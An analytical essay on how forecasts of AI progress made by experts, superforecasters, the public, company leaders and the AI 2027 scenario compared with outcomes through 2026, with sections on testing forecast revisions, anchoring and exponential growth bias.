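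LEAP members also forecast when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and superforecasters and the public answered similarly. These forecasts reach 50% in the 2030s, much closer to the actual date of September 2026 than the 2054 forecast by AI researchers surveyed in December 2024, though LEAP's question was easier to satisfy because it also counted substantial help from AI. Some members gave low probabilities for the early dates because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, so the 10% partly reflects how they thought the question would be settled.

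The institute first reported a widely repeated LEAP result as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields. Readers pointed out that members had actually forecast the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" in December 2030 as the best description of AI progress, and the institute corrected its wording. Someone who is certain that 23% will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as someone who only considers 23% the most likely share. If half of the panel chooses "rapid" in 2030, the vote share will be 27 percentage points above the forecast, but this difference can't be converted into an error in a probability.

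The Forecasting Research Institute's official accuracy report covers its 2022 tournament, not LEAP. Scoring LEAP's long-range forecasts this early is more likely to reveal underestimates than overestimates, as it is with milestone dates. For example, the median expert expects self-driving cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. If that is too optimistic, nobody will be able to confirm the error for years.

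### Todd's comparison of the groups

In an October 2026 review, Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies expected slightly too much. For instance, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

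He also reviewed five of his own LEAP forecasts. Three outcomes were within his ranges or still looked likely to be, while his forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were much too slow. He attributes many of his early errors to being unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued.

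Todd deserves credit for publishing his misses, but they also support his thesis that AI was not overhyped. He selected the forecasts, and the most striking ones concern mathematics, programming and revenue, where progress was fastest. The deadlines for several of his own forecasts have not passed. For example, he predicted that the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, though he thinks this may prove too high. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP so far, which is easy to overlook in a list of surprises.

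LEAP only partly supports his ranking. The public expects the slowest progress on most questions, but superforecasters have not always been more cautious than experts. In spring 2026, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts' median was 2030 and the public's was 2037. In 2025, superforecasters also expected AI-discovered drugs to earn 45% of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%. The 2022 tournament is better evidence for placing superforecasters last, because they gave much lower probabilities than experts to the AI results that occurred.

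### Company leaders

Todd suggests correcting company leaders' forecasts by assuming that whatever they expect within six months will take six to 18. A forecast by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, roughly fits this pattern. In January 2025 he said that his company was close to solving a Millennium Prize problem and would have the result within a year or a year and a half. Many of the more optimistic LEAP members cited his statement as evidence. The first such solution by AI came 20 months after his statement, from OpenAI.

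AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and judged four of them wrong. Three of the four came from heads of AI companies, who overestimated what AI would do by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected it to write 90% of code, Elon Musk of xAI expected it to be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce.

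AI Forecast Ledger collects the loudest predictions, by its own description, so it is no more representative than a collection of famous quotes from the 1960s. Vague wording also leaves much to the grader's judgment. *AI 2027* predicted that in 2025 AI systems would "function more like employees", and its self-assessment rated the passage containing this prediction as fairly accurate. AI Forecast Ledger counts a similar prediction by Altman as a failure.

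The leaders' boldest predictions are still unresolved. Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Altman expected artificial general intelligence during the US presidential term that ends in January 2029. If these predictions prove badly wrong, Todd's judgement that the leaders were only slightly too optimistic will hold only for their short-term predictions.

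### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over programming and then AI research, leading to superintelligence during 2027. It includes many numbers so that readers can check it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast each quantity had moved with its pace in the scenario. They found that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75%, based on preliminary newer data.

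This is the clearest case since 2025 of detailed forecasts that mostly overestimated progress. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Revenue was an exception. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the $18 billion the scenario predicted.

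The 65% depends on several choices. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%, though they consider these worse indicators. AI's speed-up of AI research came out behind schedule mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its initial size. Progress on METR's time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of their model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they had published, which contained an error.

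There is also a problem with treating the scenario as a forecast of the middle outcome. Todd points out that it describes the authors' most likely path, the mode, and that for them this came earlier than the median. The two differ whenever a long delay is possible but a very early arrival is not. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone these chances:

| Year of arrival | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | Later |
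|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20% | 15% | 12% | 10% | 8% | 35% |

The most likely single year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't reach 50% until 2030. If the milestone arrives in 2029, the forecast was two years too early judged by the mode and one year too late judged by the median, so the same forecaster seems to have both overestimated and underestimated progress. Even if all the probabilities are right, the milestone has an 80% chance of arriving after 2027. Someone who scores the scenario's date as a median will therefore usually find it too optimistic, whether or not the forecasters were biased.

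That objection is stronger for superintelligence in 2027 than for benchmark scores a few months after publication, because the mode and median should be close together over such a short period. The shortfall on SWE-bench Verified therefore probably reflects a real overestimate. But AI Digest's respondents also overestimated progress on that benchmark, so the two errors count as one surprise.

The AI Futures Project, which published one of the most aggressive scenarios of 2025, first overestimated progress and then underestimated it for early 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that AI agents' programming had improved faster than the group expected over the previous three to five months.

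### Who underestimated what

Whether each group overestimated or underestimated AI progress largely depended on how much it expected. Company leaders and *AI 2027*, which forecast the fastest progress, mostly overestimated it. AI Digest's respondents were close on most benchmarks, while LEAP's experts, superforecasters and members of the public underestimated progress on the hardest mathematics and programming tests.

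On FrontierMath, at least, the difference between AI Digest's respondents and LEAP depended more on who made the forecast than on when the outcome arrived. Progress seems to have sped up in 2026, which could also explain a difference, but AI had already beaten LEAP's 2026 forecasts on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2025. AI Digest's median FrontierMath forecast for 2025 was almost exact.

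Revenue does not follow this order. AI Digest's respondents, superforecasters and even *AI 2027* all underestimated it, by very different amounts. Forecasters overestimated the public's concern about technology and OpenAI's valuation, and most were right that employment and GDP would change little. Raising those forecasts to correct for the underestimates of revenue or of progress on hard mathematics problems would have made them worse.

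## Revisions of predicted dates for general AI

Nobody can score a forecast of general AI until it arrives, but forecasters have revised their predicted dates many times since 2020. Nordhaus's test of revisions can be applied without knowing the actual date, because forecasters who expect to revise their predictions in a particular direction should do so immediately.

Suppose a forecaster knows that next month's news will leave her giving an event a probability of either 50% or 20%, and that the two are equally likely. Her probability today should be 35%. If she says 25%, she expects to raise it by 10 points on average, and she could do that now. An efficient forecast therefore satisfies

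probability now = expected value of the probability later

Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. Anyone with a large set of forecasts can test for the property before the events happen by checking whether the average revision differs from zero.

### Steady drift in one direction

In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander worried that a series of forecasts looked too predictable. The forecast probability of Kyiv falling to Russian forces by April had dropped from 69% to 14% in two weeks, declining almost every day. If a share price did that, he wrote, someone would notice by the tenth day and bet on a further fall, which would end the pattern. He suspected that forecasters might be too slow to update, or too impressed by Ukrainian propaganda. A reader pointed out that the forecast probability of a radioactive nucleus decaying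 by a certain date also falls steadily, unless the nucleus decays and the probability jumps to 100%.

The reader's point applies to any event that could happen at any time before a deadline. Take one with a known 10% chance each year over ten years. The probability that it happens is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65.1%. After one year without the event, nine years remain and the probability is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61.3%. There is a 90% chance of this small fall and a 10% chance of a jump to 100%, so the expected probability after a year is

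0.9 × 61.3% + 0.1 × 100% = 65.1%

The expected change is zero, although the forecast will probably fall. If the event never happens, the forecast falls every year until it reaches zero, and the forecaster has made no mistake.

Such drift can also occur without a deadline. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance should expect most of the coming evidence to support it. Her forecast might have an 80% chance of rising to 85% and a 20% chance of dropping to 60%. The average is still 80%, but an observer would usually see the forecast rise. Forecasters who update too slowly also produce steady drift, so drift is some evidence of slow updating, but only weak evidence when it comes from a single question.

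*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tests Alexander's worry on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. On most of them, a rise one day made a fall the next day more likely, probably because a few stray forecasts moved the median before it recovered. The questions with the most forecasts showed slight momentum, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1 between changes on neighbouring days, which disappeared by the second day. This is reassuring about Metaculus, but momentum in predicted dates for general AI would show up over months or years.

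Such tests have to use probabilities. Log-odds suit benchmark scores, but a commenter on the same post showed that they are not a martingale, meaning that their expected future value can differ from their current value. If a forecast of 80% has an equal chance of becoming 90% or 70%, the expected probability is still 80%, but the expected log-odds rise from 1.39 to 1.52.

### Why median dates slide later

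Most forecasts of general AI are median dates, which can move later even when the forecaster has learned nothing new about the yearly chance of its arrival. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening each year from 2027 onwards. The chance that it happens within six years is 46.9%, and within seven years 52.2%, so at the end of 2026 the median date is 2033. If 2027 passes without the event, the same calculation gives 2034, and the median moves one year later with each further year of waiting.

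This drift remains even after accounting for the possibility of an early arrival. There is a 10% chance that the event happens in 2027, six years before the median, and a 90% chance that the median moves one year later, so the expected change is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 6, or 0.3 years later. The mean date starts at 2036 and moves either nine years earlier or one year later, so its expected change is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9, or zero. Forecasters who are unsure of the yearly chance should lower their estimate of it after each year without the event, which moves the median even later.

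As time passes without general AI, a forecaster's mean date for it moves later, so repeated moves to earlier dates must have another cause. They can still be rational. Suppose a forecaster sees a 70% chance that general AI arrives in 2035 by a short route and a 30% chance that it arrives in 2065 by a long one. Her mean date is 2044. New evidence will probably favour the short route and gradually move her mean date towards 2035, but there is a 30% chance that the date will end up 21 years later, at 2065. Forecasts of AI dates usually have a similar long tail of late possibilities, so a run of moves to earlier dates does not prove that the original date was biased.

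### Movement and uncertainty

A test of the average revision misses forecasters who swing too far in both directions. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, proposed a test that catches them. For a probability p, they define

movement = sum of (p(next) − p)²

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

For an efficient forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty, however the news arrives. Over a single step, the difference between the two simplifies to

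movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1) × (p − p(next))

The forecaster knows 2p − 1 at the start of the step, and the martingale property makes the expected value of p − p(next) zero, so their product also averages zero. In the example with a ten-year deadline, the expected movement in the first year is 0.1 × 0.349² + 0.9 × 0.039², or 0.0135. Uncertainty starts at 0.2271 and has an expected value of 0.2136 a year later, so its expected fall is also 0.0135.

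When forecasts move more than their fall in uncertainty justifies, this suggests that people overreact to news or forget what they knew before, while too little movement suggests that they underreact or cling to their old beliefs. Augenblick and Rabin examined forecasts by more than 3,000 people of nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014 and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. On the betting exchange Betfair, movement and the fall in uncertainty were about equal after Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

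Forecasters can pass this test and still be biased. It mainly detects probabilities that return towards 50% too often, and Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at finding a drift towards one outcome, which is what a habit of underestimating AI would produce. A single slow decline in probability cannot fail the test either. In the example, if all ten years pass without the event, the total movement is only 0.046, about a fifth of the initial uncertainty. The histories in which the event happens have much more movement, which brings the average up to the initial uncertainty.

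A forecaster who is unsure enough can move a predicted date by decades without making a mistake, whereas a forecaster whose probability keeps swinging between 1% and 99% is doing something wrong. For a mean date, the expected movement equals the expected fall in variance, so the test requires the forecaster's range as well as the date and cannot be applied to a list of medians alone.

### The Metaculus questions since 2020

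The longest series of public forecasts comes from two Metaculus questions. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks for a single system that can do several things, including passing a Turing test, scoring well on a US university admissions exam and playing video games. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets a higher bar. Their medians have moved a long way in both directions:

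| When people forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2051 | |
| Later in 2020 | 2033 | |
| 2021 to early 2022 | 2040s | |
| April 2022 | 2033 | |
| July 2022 | | June 2036 |
| September 2022 | | July 2043 |
| Undated, between then and October 2025 | January 2026 | April 2030 |
| End of October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Mid-2026 or later | September 2027 | November 2030 |

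In early 2020, the median Metaculus forecast for human-like AI was about 2051. This date is inferred from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, which reports that the median later moved to January 2026, about 25 years earlier than in the first forecasts.

In *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Alexander reported that the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI had fallen to 2033 in about a week. The fall followed three announcements: the image generator DALL-E 2, Google's language model PaLM, and the Chinchilla paper, which showed developers how to get better models from the same computing power. Alexander found it strange that these had cut the expected wait from 20 years to 10, since he could think of four or five equally exciting results in the previous decade. He also considered whether Metaculus's AI forecasters were copying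 each other's views in an information cascade, since many of them read the forum LessWrong, where the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had just published a despairing post.

The median forecast kept getting earlier into 2023. By then, a straight line through the history of the general AI question was dropping by 5.5 years per calendar year. If that trend had continued, forecasters would have expected general AI to arrive immediately by October 2025. At the end of that month, the median was June 2033, more than three years later than it had once been.

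The Metaculus forecast then moved earlier again, to November 2030 in the 2026 snapshot. Forecasters mainly thought it less likely than before that general AI would take another 20 years. The upper quartile moved from June 2045 to October 2036, while the lower quartile moved only from October 2028 to March 2028.

The group of forecasters also changed, as it did in the surveys of AI researchers. The general AI question had 1,499 participants in the undated snapshot and about 1,900 in 2026, and some volunteers do not keep their forecasts up to date. New participants probably explain little of the latest shift in the median, since only about 100 joined after October 2025, but they could explain more of the earlier shifts.

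An earlier median forecast for weakly general AI was January 2026, but that date passed without the question resolving, and the median forecast made in 2026 was still some way in the future. The delay may reflect the question's terms as much as the technology, because a single system has to meet all the conditions for the question to resolve.

### Individual forecasters in 2025 and 2026

Tracking the same forecasters over time avoids mistaking a change in who is forecasting for a change of mind. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts the predictions of 15 people and groups who have published at least two precise forecasts, including Yoshua Bengio, Demis Hassabis and Ajeya Cotra. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, several moved theirs later, including Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and only Todd moved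 his earlier. Everyone who revised their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

FutureSearch grouped the forecasts into four periods and treated somewhat different definitions of general AI as the same. The forecasters were also reacting to the same few models, so their agreement about the direction of the revisions is closer to one observation than to 15 independent ones. The author says that good forecasters should not be able to predict their next update, but also reports having a feeling about which direction it will go.

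Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has given probabilities for fixed dates, which makes his revisions easier to test. At the start of 2025, he gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029. That August, he lowered it to 15% in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had thought models might by then complete eight-hour software tasks half the time, but progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical average, with no very large jumps. He also cut his probability for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. One reader asked whether he was overreacting to a single model.

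By March 2026 he put the probability at about 26% for the start of 2029. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he explains that several new models had exceeded his expectations in quick succession. He had also expected the time horizon on software tasks with easy-to-check results to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now seemed to be about 20 times as long.

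Greenblatt has revised his forecast twice, for a total movement of 0.10² + 0.11², or 0.022, and his uncertainty has risen slightly, from 0.188 to 0.192. An efficient forecast that starts at 25% has an expected total movement of 0.188 by the time the answer is known. His movement so far is only about an eighth of that, so his one reversal is no evidence that he updates badly.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) applies the same kind of test and reports that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. This may still be compatible with the finding that company analysts overreact to the most extreme sales figures, because an extreme figure that soon reverses is weak evidence about future sales. If AI forecasters behave similarly, they will revise too much after one disappointing release and too little after several strong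 ones.

The AI Futures Project has published the most frequent updates, though for changing milestones:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 | |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
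| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves itself at a rapidly increasing rate. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. It has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives the first two dates in the table.

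In 2025, predicted dates became later partly because of a new model of AI progress. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before that point. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, partly because Kokotajlo and Lifland thought METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, down from 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly earlier dates again after adding two other measures, company revenue and AI's effect on programmers' productivity.

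The November update followed a METR investigation at Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises METR's main finding that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI itself was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. METR had to redact most of the evidence it found most informative. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. In 2025 they had moved their dates later because they assumed AI would speed up AI research only modestly, and that assumption proved wrong.

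### Whether revisions continue or reverse

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is the best check on whether individuals revise their forecasts, because the same members answered the same question twice. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, they forecast how much AI would matter by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public.

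Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level, so most of the large changes cancelled out. The superforecasters moved about 70% of the way to the experts' new average, which would make sense if they had been slower to take in news about AI. But the average of efficient forecasts also rises when the news is good, and two surveys are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The institute had not asked for general AI dates on the same terms before, so the experts' median of 2050 and the superforecasters' median of 2047 cannot be compared with an earlier round.

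In the longer series, revisions go in one direction for a year or so and then reverse. Forecasters generally moved their predicted dates later in 2021, earlier in 2022 and 2023, later in 2025, and earlier in 2026. There have been too few reversals to reliably estimate the correlation between one year's revisions and the next.

The overall shift toward earlier dates is clearer. At one point in 2020, the median forecast for weakly general AI was 2033. If forecasters had assumed the same chance of its arrival each year, six years without it would have moved the median to about 2039. Instead, the median six years later was September 2027. Forecasters have evidently seen much more progress than they expected in 2020. They may have been biased then, or their forecasts may have been reasonable and AI developers did unusually well. The size of the shift depends heavily on which 2020 forecast is the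 starting point, because the first ones that year were for about 2051.

A forecaster with bolder views than the crowd can be less accurate even if the crowd usually moves towards those views later. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd gives ten events a 90% chance each, and a bolder forecaster gives each of them 99%. If nine happen, the crowd will probably have moved towards the bolder forecaster nine times. The crowd still has the better Brier score, 0.090 against 0.098 (lower is better), because the one event that doesn't happen adds so much to the bolder forecaster's score.

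In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that many of the November revisions were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing faster internal progress. He also worries that some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If forecasters are still catching up, the probabilities they give for general AI arriving by a fixed date should on average keep rising in 2027. If they have overreacted, those probabilities should on average fall by more than the passing of time alone would explain.

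## Anchoring and misjudged exponential growth

Psychologists have run controlled experiments on two errors of judgement that could make people too slow to raise their forecasts. In anchoring, people start from a number they have just seen and don't move far enough from it. In exponential growth bias, they treat exponential growth as if it were linear. Either error would usually make forecasts of AI progress too low, because the latest score or sales figure is the obvious starting point and the next one is nearly always higher.

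### Anchoring experiments

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which a wheel of fortune produced a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel land on 10 and 45% among those who saw it land on 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce this anchoring effect.

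In another experiment, high school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Their median answer was 2,250. Students who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median answer of 512, presumably because multiplying the first few gave them a smaller starting point. The correct answer is 40,320, so both groups adjusted far too little from their starting points.

Tversky and Kahneman also use anchoring to explain why people underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. In an experiment by Bar-Hillel, most participants preferred a bet with a 50% chance of winning to one that paid if they drew at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag in which 10% of the marbles were red. The second bet wins 52% of the time. AI records are similar, because a record is broken if any one company succeeds.

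Anchoring has replicated well. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reports the results of repeating four anchoring questions in 36 samples totalling 6,344 participants. The average answers of the low-anchor and high-anchor groups differed by 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant for every question in every sample. For instance, people who read that New York is more than 1,500 miles from San Francisco guessed 2,850 miles on average, while those who read that it is less than 6,000 miles away guessed 3,990.

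Those anchors were true statements, and it is fairly reasonable to assume that someone who mentions 6,000 miles chose that number for a reason. The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results and finds a smaller but still large average effect of 0.83 standard deviations. Its evidence suggests the effect is weaker, or even absent, when the anchor is a random number or when people have an incentive to be accurate. The latest benchmark score is not random, so people who forecast from it may anchor strongly, but they also have good reason to start there.

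### Anchoring among professional forecasters

Campbell and Sharpe (2009), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, looked for the same habit in forecasts of monthly US economic figures. They suspected that forecasters stay too close to the figures for recent months. Let E be the best available forecast, A the anchor and λ the weight that forecasters put on E. The published forecast F is then

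F = λ × E + (1 − λ) × A

which rearranges to

E − F = ((1 − λ)/λ) × (F − A)

The left side is the error that a well-informed reader should expect. Campbell and Sharpe therefore estimated

error = a + γ × (F − A) + noise

where γ = (1 − λ)/λ. Without anchoring, γ is zero. If γ is positive, the outcome tends to be further from the anchor than the forecast was.

In the 2007 version of the paper, Campbell and Sharpe applied this to ten series of forecasts from the 1990s to March 2006. γ was positive in all ten when the anchor was the previous month's figure. When they used whichever anchor fit each series better, the previous month's figure or the average of the previous three months, γ was statistically significant in eight. It was 0.71 for consumer confidence, which means a weight of about 40% on the previous month's figure, and 0.25 for retail sales, which means 20% on the anchor. For retail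 sales, the gap between forecast and anchor explained a quarter of the variation in the errors.

Campbell and Sharpe also estimated separate coefficients for the forecast and the anchor, which should be equal and opposite if anchoring is the cause. For consumer confidence, the coefficients were 0.76 and −0.74. But the two do not conclude that the forecasters were irrational, because professionals may have career reasons to stay close to a number everyone knows. Bond traders seem to have understood the habit, since interest rates responded to the part of each surprise that anchoring could not predict and hardly at all to the rest.

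The average error was close to zero for most of these series, because anchored forecasts are too low before a rise and too high before a fall. If a quantity only rises, the errors don't cancel. Suppose the best forecast is always a rise of 10 points and forecasters put 60% of the weight on it. They expect 6 points and fall short by 4 every time. The shortfall doesn't build up as it does under adaptive expectations, because each forecast starts from the latest actual figure. Campbell and Sharpe's regression could not distinguish this anchoring from a constant bias, because F − A is 6 and the error is 4 in every round. Detecting anchoring in AI forecasts requires questions on which people expected different amounts of progress.

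### Exponential growth

In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue series of numbers that grew exponentially. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* summarises the result. If a series grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people's answers fit a factor of α × e^(βb), with α about 1 and β typically below 0.2. A quantity that doubles at every step is 32 times as large after five steps, but someone with β = 0.2 expects it only to double in that time. As the paper's title indicates, showing people more of the series does not help.

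Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people extend trends on scatterplots. The participants extended straight lines precisely and with little bias, but they consistently underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy. Anchoring alone doesn't easily explain this, since people who stay too close to the last data point should underestimate straight lines as well.

The error also appears in household finance. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, Stango and Zinman (2009) found that households with a stronger bias borrow more and save less than otherwise similar households. A related paper, *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, uses a 1983 survey in which US households estimated the total cost of buying $1,000 of furniture in 12 monthly instalments, and then the implied interest rate. The most common total was $1,200. Because the buyer owes less each month, that total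 implies an annual rate of about 35%, but the most common stated rate was 18%. More than 99% of the errors were underestimates. Stango and Zinman think people probably took their answers from market rates, such as those on credit cards, so anchoring may partly explain this error too.

Presenting the same growth differently can reduce underestimation. In *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021), one group learned that infections were growing by 26% a day, and another that they were doubling every three days, which is almost the same rate. The correct answer was nearly one million cases, but the median estimate was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second. The share of people who were biased was 90% in the first group and 67% in the second.

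Lammers and colleagues (2020) found in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* that Americans underestimated the growth in cases over the previous five days by 46%. They reduced the bias by having people work out the growth in several smaller steps, according to *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, a partial replication with students.

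Experiments with logarithmic graphs have had mixed results. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, participants' predictions were nearly correct on a logarithmic scale and far too low on an ordinary one. But in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people who saw a logarithmic scale overestimated growth. People also seem to be poor judges of whether they need help. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) found that what participants would pay for help with the arithmetic had little to do with how much it would benefit them.

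AI forecasters often see growth expressed as a doubling time, the more helpful form, because METR's time horizon is usually described that way. Their forecasts of the time horizon have implied growth at about the average past pace or faster, so exponential growth bias does not explain the errors in those forecasts well.

Benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve, so they grow roughly exponentially only while they are low. Suppose a score starts at 2% and rises by 0.7 in log-odds each round. It goes to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 58%, 73% and 85%. A forecaster who expects the last rise to repeat would predict 21% after the 14% score, which is 4 points too low, and 89% after the 73% score, which is 4 points too high. Straight-line extrapolation of benchmark scores should therefore produce underestimates in the lower half of the scale and overestimates in the upper half.

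### Outdated baselines in the AI Digest survey

AI Digest's survey for 2025 showed respondents the best existing result next to each question, which gave them an obvious anchor. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reproduces this background information, some of which was out of date.

For SWE-bench Verified, the survey first listed a best score of 55%. While the survey was open, the record rose to 62%, and OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3. The organisers replaced the 55% figure only after several weeks, and Epoch AI found that some of the lower forecasts were still based on it. Binksmith and colleagues later decided not to count the 71.7%, because o3 had five attempts at each problem. Early respondents may have started from a baseline up to 7 points too low, and later ones from a baseline almost 10 points too high. The final median forecast was still too high, so the outdated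 baseline did not lower it enough to cause an underestimate.

On Cybench, respondents saw a best score of 35%. The organisers did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had started from 45% and expected the same rise in log-odds, their median forecast would have been 71% instead of 62%, and the error would have fallen from 20 percentage points to 11.

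The $4.7 billion revenue baseline was out of date because it included a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. The median forecast was 3.4 times that baseline. The same growth from the correct $6.4 billion would have given $21.8 billion and removed about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth.

Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue with the total for the year, but this probably doesn't explain much. Of the 33 who explained their forecasts, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and only two clearly meant the full-year total. The median also doesn't suggest that people extrapolated linearly, because extending the survey's past figures in a straight line would have given less than $10 billion. Respondents also saw OpenAI's own projection of $11.6 billion for 2025, which may have been a second anchor.

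### The share of progress that forecasters expected

If respondents anchored equally on every benchmark, they should have expected about the same share of the actual progress each time. This share is the forecast minus the baseline, divided by the result minus the baseline, with all three in log-odds. On Cybench, the baseline of 35% is −0.62, the forecast of 62% is 0.49 and the result of 82% is 1.52. Respondents expected a rise of 1.11 and the actual rise was 2.14, so they expected 52% of the actual progress.

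| Benchmark | Baseline first shown | Expected rise, log-odds | Actual rise, log-odds | Share expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 1.11 | 2.14 | 52% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 1.53 | 2.10 | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 3.49 | 3.52 | 99% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 1.79 | 1.24 | 144% |

These shares do not fit uniform anchoring. Anchoring as strong as Campbell and Sharpe found for consumer confidence would give shares of around 60%, and anchoring on the baseline cannot make people expect more progress than they otherwise would. Correcting the baselines makes the shares differ even more. The share for Cybench falls to 40% with a baseline of 45%, and the share for SWE-bench rises to 158% with a baseline of 62%. Across the four benchmarks, respondents expected 88% of the total rise.

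Unexpected results also affect the shares, so four benchmarks cannot rule out mild anchoring. For example, if progress on SWE-bench was unusually slow in 2025, even anchored forecasts could have been too high. But respondents clearly used other information, such as companies' efforts on SWE-bench. A few forecast RE-Bench scores above the theoretical maximum. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 also tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later.

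Straight-line thinking explains the errors somewhat better. It predicts underestimates on the three benchmarks that started below 50% and an overestimate on SWE-bench, which is what happened. But it also predicts that the largest underestimate would be on FrontierMath, which started at 2%, and the error there was close to zero.

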